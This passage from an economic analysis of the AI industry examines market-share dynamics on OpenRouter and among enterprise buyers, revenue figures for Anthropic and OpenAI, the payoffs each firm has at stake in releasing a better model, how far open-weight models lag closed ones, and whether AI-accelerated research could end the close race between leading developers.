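A larger study, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), tempers this by adding records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which show what individual firms use. In any given month, more than half the firms used a single model. Most of those using several used one for over 90% of their work, which looks more like trying out alternatives than dividing up tasks. An app can show a broad mix of models because it has many users, each with a favorite.

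Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model usually kept its place for only a few months, and that none of the ten most used models in December 2025 had existed ten months earlier. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter use at some point that year. So the lead in sales changed often, at least among customers who can switch easily.

Prices moved much less. Developers that keep their models private changed a model's price in only 1.8% of weeks. Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90% less than private models with similar test scores, but had under 30% of use. In a preliminary estimate, cutting a price by 1% raised use by slightly more than 1%. A seller that cut its price would therefore take in about the same revenue while paying for more computing. Demand responds far less to price than in Bertrand's model, which suggests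 that second place can still be profitable.

### How long the gain lasts

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures how quickly a model loses its share of revenue. It combines OpenRouter's weekly usage figures from February 2024 to October 2026 with prices and test scores, covering 358 model versions from 41 developers. A version never changes after its release, so if its sales fall, the cause is usually a better or cheaper alternative.

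The typical frontier version lost half its revenue share within 12 weeks after its first month on sale. After a year it had lost 96%. Share fell fastest in programming, where half was gone in nine weeks. Losing half took about seven months in role-play, and in translation share did not decline.

#### Whose releases cause the decline

Rivals release comparable models more than once every two weeks, so comparing the weeks before and after a release can't show who gains the share that a model version loses. A version's share fell by about 23% in the four weeks after such a release, but it also fell by about 21% in the few periods without one.

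Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at which models gained usage. They assumed that versions at least 26 weeks old, with unchanged prices, did not themselves become more or less appealing. If the combined share of these old versions falls by 5% in a week, the alternatives must have become more attractive, and the researchers can see from the usage figures which ones grew.

By this method, newer versions from rival developers took about four-fifths of the share that a frontier version lost in its first year. The developer's own newer versions took 10% to 14%, and price cuts on older models accounted for almost none of the loss. The developer's portion rose to about a third when Zhang and colleagues allowed for customers favoring models from the same developer. The rivals' portion fell to 53% when the fixed group included only versions at least a year old, so it seems safe to say that rivals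 take more than half.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception, and Zhang and colleagues found the same thing as Fradkin did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had over 80% of OpenRouter's paid revenue in early 2025 and lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release. This is the replacement effect again, since a firm with most of the market has mainly its own customers to win. GPT-4o was more typical. Its share reached 18%, then declined in steps as rivals released new models, and fell below 1% within a year of its launch.

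#### Share and money

A model's revenue can hold steady as its market share falls if the market is growing. The median frontier version still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than at the start, because OpenRouter's paid revenue had grown about twelvefold. If the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' total revenue, its revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

Zhang and colleagues converted this into a multiplier. A frontier version's lifetime sales equal 0.40 years of sales at its early rate if the market isn't growing, and 0.53 to 0.65 years if the market grows about as fast as the developers' revenue. To repay its development cost at a 60% margin, a version needs early yearly sales of roughly three times that cost.

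A developer's lead outlasts the model version that produced it. When a release puts a developer ahead of the other top firms, the gap closes by about 40% to 50% a year, and the extra revenue carries over to the developer's later models with no measurable decline in the first year. The developer keeps this benefit only if it continues to release models.

#### How strongly customers respond to quality

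Zhang and colleagues measured capability in units of one standard deviation, a measure of how much the models on sale typically differ. The frontier advanced by about one unit a year. A one-unit advantage over competing models multiplied a version's share relative to theirs by about 15. They used this relationship to predict how fast models should lose share in each of 12 uses. The predictions were close on average, although translation was a clear exception.

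In the same demand model, a firm gains less from an improvement when its rival is stronger, which is one of Athey and Schmutzler's conditions for the leader to invest more. This holds unless the firm's version has more than about 68% of the market, including free models, and none did. The result depends partly on the type of demand model used, so it isn't a direct observation.

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether business stealing causes too much investment in AI. They estimated that the profit a developer takes from rivals by improving its model is about three-quarters of the benefit its customers receive without paying for it. On that basis, developers invest too little. But the calculation counts only profits, customers' benefits and computing costs, so it leaves out any danger from developing AI quickly.

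### How market shares move when customers stay

Companies that buy AI seem more loyal than OpenRouter's customers, yet their spending has also shifted quickly between providers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. But only 11% of teams changed provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from their existing provider.

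The figures on switching come from Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, a survey of 150 technical decision-makers in the summer of 2025. The other 23% didn't change models. Menlo is a venture capital firm that has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter, so it benefits if people believe Anthropic is gaining customers and keeping them.

Other sources give very different shares. The venture capital firm a16z, an investor in OpenAI, put OpenAI at about 56% of spending in a January 2026 survey of 100 very large companies. Langfuse (2025), which makes software for monitoring AI applications, reported 55% for OpenAI and only 7% for Anthropic in September 2025. These sources cover different customers, and Langfuse's figures don't come from a survey of spending. They all show OpenAI's share falling, so the decline is much better established than the size of the shares.

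When a market is growing fast, market shares can change without much switching between developers. Menlo Ventures estimated that spending on access to models through an API, a direct connection between a customer's software and the model, rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about half a year. The increase made up 58% of the new total, so a developer could have gained a lot of share by winning most of it, even if no customers had moved their existing spending.

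A company can also move its spending without dropping a provider. Costa cites a16z's finding that 81% of the large companies it surveyed were using or testing models from at least three developers. A company that shifts nine-tenths of its budget from OpenAI to Anthropic may not count as having "changed provider". In the 11% figure, a small start-up also counts the same as a company that spends millions of dollars a month.

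Anthropic's own figures suggest that most of its growth came from existing customers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026. On the usual definition, customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much. Total revenue had grown about twelvefold, so those customers would account for roughly three-quarters of current revenue. The retention figure doesn't show how much of their extra spending would otherwise have gone to a rival.

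Some companies switched from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it became the best model available, according to a passage from Menlo's 2024 report quoted by Willison (2024). But much of the business at stake in a release seems to be spending that customers haven't yet committed. A leader can therefore lose a large part of its growth to a better model while keeping nearly all of its customers.

### What rivals' share prices suggest

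When a firm releases a better model, the fall in a rival's market value should reflect all the profits investors expect the rival to lose, including in later years. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared two Chinese models that were close to the frontier when released. DeepSeek R1 came out in January 2025 at a very low price, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed in July 2026 at a price much closer to that of the leading models.

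| Change in price | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia (AI chips) | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| OpenAI | no data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic | no data | −1.8% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI developer) | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI developer) | no data | −35.1% |

After DeepSeek released R1, investors mainly sold chip companies, apparently because they thought AI would need fewer chips, so their reaction is weak evidence about business stealing between AI developers. After the release of Kimi K3, the biggest stock market losses were at Zhipu AI and MiniMax, which sold similar models and lacked the large American firms' sales networks and other products. If investors were right, a strong release by a follower takes business mainly from other followers, and the leader stands to lose less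 from it than the follower stands to gain.

Taboga doesn't claim that the releases caused these changes. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip stocks as the war between the United States and Iran escalated again. The prices for OpenAI and Anthropic come from futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, where there may have been few buyers and sellers.

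A lack of computing power also limited how much business Moonshot could take from rivals. Within days of the release, demand exceeded capacity and Moonshot paused new subscriptions. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 soon afterwards and took first place on a widely used index of model performance.

### Revenue in late 2026

Published figures for AI revenue often conflict because they measure different things. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four widely cited figures for 2025. The lowest, $37 billion, covers American companies' spending on generative AI, and the highest, $1.478 trillion, covers all AI spending worldwide. Many developers also quote a run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) puts Anthropic's run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion five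 months later, so a figure a few months old can be badly out of date.

Quarterly results are a safer basis. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), most of it came from customers who pay per token, and a smaller part from subscriptions.

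*The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) puts OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, based on a report in the *Wall Street Journal*. There is no comparable figure for Google, because it sells much of its AI as part of its office software and cloud services. Anthropic counts the full price that customers pay for its models through cloud companies, which makes its revenue look larger than that of a firm that counts only its own share.

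Competition has lowered prices somewhat. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new versions and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is small compared with its $5.4 billion in revenue growth, and doesn't look like the result of a price war.

### The stakes in Claude Opus 5

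Claude Opus 5 is a useful case because it came out at the start of the third quarter and reached the top of the index. The aim is to estimate how much Anthropic, the leader, and OpenAI, the follower, each stood to gain by being the one to release such a model.

The estimate rests on these assumptions:

1. Anthropic and OpenAI earn $68 billion and $40 billion a year, four times their third-quarter revenue. Other developers have 20% of the market, which makes the total $135 billion and gives Anthropic about 50% and OpenAI 30%.
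2. Customers might move 30% of this spending to a better model. The low case is 10%, close to the proportion of teams in Menlo's survey that changed provider. The high case is 60%, which would mean that most spending on tokens moves as freely as on OpenRouter.
3. The release is worth three months of progress at the frontier. By Zhang and colleagues' estimates, this doubles a firm's appeal to customers who are willing to move. Each firm's share of their spending is its appeal divided by the total appeal of all firms.
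4. The new model replaces the firm's old one. Prices and total spending stay the same whoever releases it.
5. The gain is worth half a year of extra sales, with a range of 0.40 to 0.65 years based on Zhang and colleagues' multipliers.
6. The firm keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar after paying for computing, with a range of 40 to 80 cents.

Under these assumptions, the movable spending would divide as follows, with rounded figures:

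| | Neither releases the model | Anthropic releases it | OpenAI releases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 67% | 38% |
| OpenAI | 30% | 20% | 46% |
| Others | 20% | 13% | 15% |

For Anthropic, the difference between releasing the model itself and OpenAI releasing it is 28 percentage points of about $40 billion, or $11.4 billion a year. Half a year of that is $5.7 billion, of which Anthropic keeps 60%, or $3.4 billion. The same steps give the other stakes. Each range runs from the result using all the low values to the result using all the high values.

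| Payoff to releasing the model | Anthropic, the leader | OpenAI, the follower |
|---|---|---|
| If the rival would stand still | $2.0bn ($0.4bn–$7.0bn) | $2.0bn ($0.3bn–$6.8bn) |
| If the rival would release it instead | $3.4bn ($0.6bn–$11.9bn) | $3.2bn ($0.6bn–$11.0bn) |

The leader and the follower have almost the same stake in both rows. By the forum argument about disk drives, the follower would have a much larger stake in the first row, but here even the leader has only half of the movable spending, so it still has plenty of customers to win. In the second row, the leader has a small advantage under the joint-profit rule because the two firms together would have 87% of the movable spending after Anthropic's release and 85% after OpenAI's.

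#### What would change the ranking

The dollar amounts are very uncertain, mostly because nobody knows how much spending can move. The ranking of the two firms depends on other assumptions.

The estimate assumes that each firm improves on its own current model by the same amount. If the new model would instead be equally good whichever firm released it, as in Vickers's auctions, then with these numbers OpenAI would have the larger stake when its old model was more than about five weeks of progress behind Anthropic's.

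A difference in margins could easily outweigh this. If OpenAI kept 40 cents of each extra dollar while Anthropic kept 60, OpenAI's stake in the second row would fall to $2.1 billion. Pejic reports that OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's, but operating losses include research and other costs, so they don't measure the margin on extra sales.

Customer loyalty might also differ between the firms. If Anthropic's business customers are less likely to switch providers than OpenAI's customers, both firms would have less at stake, and neither would clearly gain the stronger incentive to innovate.

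#### A rough check

The revenue figures neither confirm the estimate nor rule it out. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, and Pejic puts both firms' growth at roughly 50%, which shows no sign of a large shift from OpenAI to Anthropic. But Opus 5 was on sale for only about ten weeks of the quarter, and Zhang and colleagues found that customers take five or six weeks to complete half of their move to a new model. Under the central assumptions, Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's would have risen by only about 7% in that time, too little to detect from such rough growth rates. OpenAI's own releases could also have hidden the effect.

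### Errors to avoid

#### Treating OpenRouter as the whole market

OpenRouter customers were spending a little over $200,000 a day when Fradkin studied the platform in April 2025. That is about $75 million a year, less than 1% of Menlo's mid-2025 estimate of API spending. OpenRouter's data exclude both consumer products such as ChatGPT and large companies' negotiated contracts. About half of the usage that has been categorized is programming.

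Zhang and colleagues describe OpenRouter's customers as the most sensitive to price and capability. Companies that have tested a model carefully and built it into their systems probably switch more slowly. Chatbot users may move to a new version overnight because the developer changes the default, but that replaces the developer's own older model and takes no business from rivals. OpenRouter data are therefore good evidence of how customers behave when they are free to switch, but they probably overstate how much business a typical release takes from rivals.

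#### Treating tokens as revenue

Taboga estimates that the private models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI accounted for 64% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025, 62% a year later and 23% in July 2026. Their weekly use grew almost fortyfold over the same period, from 0.34 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion, but use of other models, many of them Chinese, grew faster.

These other models are also much cheaper. Taboga cites average 2025 prices of $1.86 per million tokens for private models and $0.23 for open ones. At those prices, 23% of the tokens would bring in about 70% of the revenue. Prices have since changed, so the 70% is only a rough guide, but token share can clearly be a poor measure of what the leading firms earn.

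#### Treating revenue as profit

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. The company blamed $5.0 billion of computing bought at short notice, which costs much more than computing under its long contracts, and $2.0 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations.

A better model can still earn money despite the loss, because much of an AI developer's spending goes on research and wouldn't change if it won more customers that quarter. The payoff depends on the margin on extra sales. That margin is lower than the firm's average when it has to rent expensive computing to serve new customers, which is a reason to take the lower part of the 40-to-80-cent range seriously.

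Anthropic's net loss is even less useful, because $94 billion of the $104 billion loss for the first nine months of 2026 was an accounting adjustment related to the company's financing (AP, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026).

#### Ignoring future dominance

The estimate for Opus 5 counts about half a year of extra sales, because each version soon becomes obsolete. But the developer may still be ahead when it releases the next one. Suppose the extra revenue fades only as fast as a developer's lead, by about 45% a year, and the firm values money a year from now at about 10% less than money today. The gain would then be worth 1.4 years of extra sales. The amount Anthropic stands to lose if it is overtaken would rise from $3.4 billion to $9.8 billion, and the amount for OpenAI from $3.2 billion to $9.1 billion.

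Even this leaves out what a firm can do with the money. Pejic argues that more cash often leads directly to better models, and that Anthropic's stock market listing gave it a source of capital that OpenAI lacks. If so, extra sales today also improve a firm's chances in later releases. Investors who expect this will pay for a lead that looks unprofitable on current sales, and a firm that can easily raise their money can keep competing through several unprofitable releases.

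## How close the AI race is, and what besides payoffs keeps it close

Anthropic and OpenAI had nearly equal stakes in a better model, according to the estimate for Claude Opus 5. One firm can still be far ahead of another with equal stakes, so one has to measure the gap and then work out how much of it payoffs explain.

### Three ways to measure a gap

The simplest measure of the gap between two models is the difference in their scores on the same tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led an index of general capability with 368 points on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337. This 31-point difference is hard to interpret without knowing how fast scores rise.

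Raschka therefore converted the scores into time by looking up when a closed model first reached 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had done so 93 days earlier, so Kimi was about three months behind. When Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. It then grew by 29 days without Kimi getting any worse, because a lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. It therefore matters whether the lag is measured on the day of release or today.

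A lag also looks backward, while lead time, as defined earlier, is how long the follower still needs. The two are equal only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did:

lead time = lag × (leader's recent pace / follower's pace)

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, in hours of human work. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. Mozilla puts open models 4.4 months behind, so at the closed models' pace, closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long. Open models, at their own faster pace, would reach the closed models' current level in 3.1 months, so the lead time is shorter than the lag. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, though a small change in either doubling time would change that projection a lot.

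The last measure is how many times the lead changes hands. It shows whether anyone can pass the leader, but not by how much, and staggered release dates alone can change the lead. The count also depends on the test. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on a set of tests they had chosen, though they still preferred Fable for their own daily work. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release.

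### The leading developers in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI were level in late November, when the best public model from each scored about 174 on an index run by the research group Epoch AI (Parekh, 2026, *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*). Both models had come out that autumn, so the firms reached that score within weeks of each other. Epoch AI equates 8 points on the index with about four months, so a two-point error in the comparison could hide a month's lead for either firm.

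Google's position depends on how models are judged. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes a three-way race in October, with Anthropic ahead on test scores and Google ahead on Arena, a site that ranks models by which answers people prefer. Data from inside the companies also suggest that Google was not far behind OpenAI. Figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) imply that OpenAI's models could complete 12-minute tasks with 80% reliability and Google's could complete 9-minute ones. Each company measured its own work, so the 3-minute difference may not mean much.

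xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, seems to have been further back. Benaich doesn't count it among the three firms in the race, and Pejic writes that its Grok models lack clout in the market, though that is a judgment about sales more than about capability.

Commentators disagree about who is in the race. Parekh wrote of a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight days later, Pejic wrote of one between Anthropic and Google, mainly because of their finances and Google's chips. By the definitions used here, Anthropic and OpenAI were in a close race in late 2026, Google was probably in it too, and xAI probably wasn't.

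### Open-weight models, task by task

Several groups' measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from three to ten months. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) shows how much the measured lag depends on the choice of test. On one headline index, the lag had been shrinking since 2024, and a straight line fitted to the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. But the average lag across 18 benchmarks had hardly changed. On that date, Raschka's index showed a lag of three months.

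*How far behind are open models?* compares nine benchmarks with public questions to eight with private ones. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), both include tests of cybersecurity skills.

| What the tests cover | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
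| General capability, 3 December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| General capability, average for early 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Average of 18 benchmarks, June 2026 | just under 5 months | Dborin |
| Cybersecurity, models of mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
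| Benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Benchmarks with private questions | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

Anyone will probably be able to download a model with today's best hacking abilities in six or seven months, rather than the three months that Raschka's index implies. Results on the private benchmarks suggest that the general lag may also be longer than the index shows. Cloutier and colleagues point out that developers can easily raise a model's score on a public test by training it on tasks that closely resemble the test.

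It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Open models have gained ground in cybersecurity, where AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On general capability, Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months in October 2025, but its later estimate was a month longer. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the gap was widest, at nearly ten months, with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, while *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

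### Models that developers keep to themselves

All these figures cover models that the public can use. Developers finish training a model well before they release it, and some wait longer than others. So the gap between two firms' laboratories is:

private lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also estimate that if Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5. If Anthropic also held Fable 5.1 for 114 days after training, while Moonshot held Kimi K3.1 Pro for 30, then the 64-day lag between the two models' releases would correspond to a 148-day lag between the dates they finished training.

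The correction could favor either Anthropic or OpenAI. In November OpenAI published a chart of how well its models predict text, on a scale where lower is better. Parekh reads it as showing about 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for a model that OpenAI hasn't released. On that reading, the unreleased model is further ahead of GPT-6.2 than GPT-6.2 is of GPT-6. But Anthropic has unreleased models too, and each company measures this on its own data, so nobody outside the companies can say which has the better unreleased models.

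### Who has led since 2023

The record below follows Cloutier and colleagues up to August 2026, and Benaich, Parekh and Raschka after that.

| Period | Ahead among released models |
|---|---|
| March 2023 to September 2024 | OpenAI, with GPT-4 and its successors |
| September 2024 to early 2025 | OpenAI, with o1, which reasons at length before it answers |
| Most of 2025 | OpenAI and Google by turns, with models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
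| Late 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in most experts' opinion |
| Summer 2026 | Disputed between Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
| October 2026 | Anthropic on test scores, Google in users' votes |
| Late November 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI level on Epoch AI's index |
| 3 December 2026 | Anthropic on Raschka's index |

OpenAI led alone for about two years, and no company has held an undisputed lead for long since then. Releases have also become more frequent. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a model every 51 days on average, compared with 213 days between frontier releases in the first period and 120 in the second. At that rate, a lead of a month or two may only reflect the timing of releases.

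Raschka's index gives one hint that a firm is pulling ahead. Anthropic's models were the first to reach 323 points in June 2026 and 337 in September, and Anthropic led again in December. This is weak evidence, though, because Epoch AI's index shows a tie.

### What payoffs leave unexplained

Payoffs affect how hard a firm tries, while imitation, chips, capital and AI research tools affect how much progress it makes with a given effort. Comparing a firm's progress with its spending can help separate these effects. If a follower catches up while spending far less than the leader did, a large payoff can't fully explain how it caught up.

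#### Imitation

Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one laboratory pulls ahead with an advance, and the others work out what it did and copy it. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight developers took to match the first closed model of each. Those developers took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, released in September 2024, 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, and six months to match GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each era, though that is only two halvings. Catch-up times can fall while the lag behind the newest models stays about the same, because the leaders have moved on by the time an open model matches the first model of an era.

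Firms copy each other in several ways:

- **Distillation** means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The copier needs only access to the stronger model, which its owner sells to the public.
- **Published research** tells rivals where to look. Cloutier and colleagues note that a paper from OpenAI and its hiring of the researcher Noam Brown both pointed towards reasoning models. By mid-2024, before o1 came out, every major laboratory was publishing related work.
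- **Open weights** give a developer a finished model to study or build on.
- **Staff moves** carry unpublished knowledge. Researchers who left Meta helped found the French company Mistral. In the timeline in Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, its first major model appears in September 2023, two months after Meta's Llama 2.

All of these narrow the gap, but copying alone can't put a follower ahead. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training models directly on feedback from their users. A follower with few users can't copy that. The post describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because Interconnects expects closed models to keep unlocking more valuable tasks.

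Secrecy also limits imitation. When the evaluation group METR studied research at Anthropic in 2026, the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks rivals would catch up faster if they knew more.

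Open-weight developers earn far less per token than the leaders, yet they have stayed within months of them. This suggests that catching up is cheap, and it is some evidence that imitation, apart from payoffs, helps keep the race close. A better test would come when a leader restricts access to a model. If followers then fall further behind while spending the same amount, they were relying on copying.

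#### Chips

Most AI developers buy their chips from Nvidia, so a new generation of chips helps all of them at about the same time. This narrows the gaps between them, much as in the model by Iskhakov and colleagues, where either firm can buy the latest technology. Google designs its own chips, and Pejic counts them among Google's main advantages because the company also owns the data centers and products that use them. But Google shares part of the benefit by renting these chips to other developers, including Anthropic. A chip shortage would widen the gaps, since firms with large advance orders would get most of the supply.

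If chips keep the race close, firms should improve together soon after a new generation of chips arrives, regardless of what each stands to earn. Each firm's progress should instead follow its own spending if payoffs keep the race close.

Chips and computing power aren't enough by themselves to keep a company close to the lead. Amazon designs AI chips and runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, but on Raschka's index its best open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind in December. Moonshot, a much smaller company, was 93 days behind. Payoffs may partly explain Amazon's position. Pejic notes that Amazon works heavily with other companies' models, so it has less to gain from having the best one itself.

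#### Capital and computing power

The cost of training keeps the number of leading firms small. It also keeps those firms close together if investors fund all of them, as they did in late 2026. Parekh puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at about $895 billion, about 19% more than OpenAI's $750 billion or so. Investors valued each company at roughly $1.2 trillion.

Pejic expects this to change. Anthropic raised $107 billion from its IPO and a related private share sale, while OpenAI is making much larger losses and might have to accept a lower valuation to raise more money. If OpenAI had to cut its computing budget, it could fall behind even if winning were still worth just as much to it.

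Capital is hard to separate from payoffs, because investors fund AI companies in expectation of profits and, as Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, revenue pays for computing. The clearest evidence of capital's separate effect comes from firms that can fund AI with money from their other businesses. Google has stayed near the front this way. Meta could also afford to do this, and in July 2024 its Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind the frontier. But its next model, Llama 4, disappointed, and by late 2026 Pejic didn't count Meta among the leaders. Money seems necessary for staying close, but Meta's case shows that it isn't enough.

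### AI that speeds up its makers' research

A leader in AI has an advantage that a leader in disk drives didn't have, because its product can help design the next one. Its lead could compound if the better model makes its research faster than its rivals'.

#### How much research AI already does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents, meaning AI models that carry out tasks on their own, finish research work without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned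 that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Taken literally, these answers mean the agents are worth as much as 43% more computing power or 67% more staff. That is a substantial advantage over a firm with no agents, but every leading developer has them.

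There is less evidence that agents can run research by themselves. Benaich describes Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch program, in which an agent edits training code, runs five-minute experiments overnight on a single chip and keeps the changes that help. This automates a useful part of research, but Benaich adds that nobody has yet demonstrated sustained improvement without human direction. Benaich thinks agents still have to learn which experiments to choose and when to abandon a familiar approach.

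METR reached a similar conclusion about judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which models did well on tasks with checkable answers. METR also asked the models to design new evaluations. Its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

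#### Whether it has made progress faster

METR's study of Anthropic found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Such evidence separates the effect of research automation from that of payoffs, because it compares progress with training compute, one of the main things a firm spends money on.

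The estimate is rough. Depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one. It was 1.9 in the main analysis and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that Anthropic is pulling away. If the leader moves at 1.9 times the old pace and a follower at 1.4, the gap grows each year by six months of progress at the old pace, which would take the follower over four months to cover. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR offered two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The tie between Anthropic and OpenAI in late November also suggests that Anthropic wasn't pulling away, at least in released models.

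More AI labor doesn't necessarily produce a proportional increase in research. In a discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, one reader argued that if researchers spend half their time on essential work other than coding, even instant coding can only double their output. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but that the company's computing power had also grown, which makes it hard to tell how much AI agents contributed.

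#### Why a faster pace need not mean a longer lead

Suppose each firm's pace depends only on how good its own best model is. Measure progress in months of work at the old pace, and let each such month add one-twelfth of the original pace to the firm's speed. A firm that starts at zero has then made this much progress after t months:

progress = 12 × (e^(t/12) − 1)

A leader that is three months ahead starts with an advantage of 3.4 units. A year later the follower has reached 20.6 and the leader 29.9, so the advantage has grown to 9.3. But the follower is still three months behind, because it follows the same path three months later. The time lag stays constant under any rule in which a firm's pace depends only on its own capability.

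So research automation of this kind widens the gap in capability without changing the gap in time. The leader gets further ahead in time only if something else differs between the firms, for instance if the leader also gets more computing power or if followers can no longer copy it. A follower narrows the gap in time if it can use the leader's released models in its own research.

The larger gap in capability could still end the race by changing the payoffs. If being three months behind once meant having a slightly worse product and now means having a far worse one, the follower will lose more customers and may no longer be able to pay for its next model. Research automation would then have produced a dominant leader.

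### Whether the race will stay close

The case that the race will stay close rests mostly on what has happened so far. Rivals have copied every major advance since 2023 within months, including reasoning models and coding agents. Several firms now have AI that speeds up their research, but none has demonstrated AI that keeps improving itself without human direction. Naam adds that the tasks AI does reliably inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than benchmark trends suggest, with the benchmark-based estimate for the best models on 1 September over 100 times what either company measured on its own tasks. If Naam is right, sudden compounding from self-improvement is some way off.

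The case that the close race will soon end rests on the acceleration of AI progress since late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, though Anthropic removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Benaich cites Anthropic's own index, on which Claude led 26% of the measured research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect that in 2027 some company will have AI researchers so good that it would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

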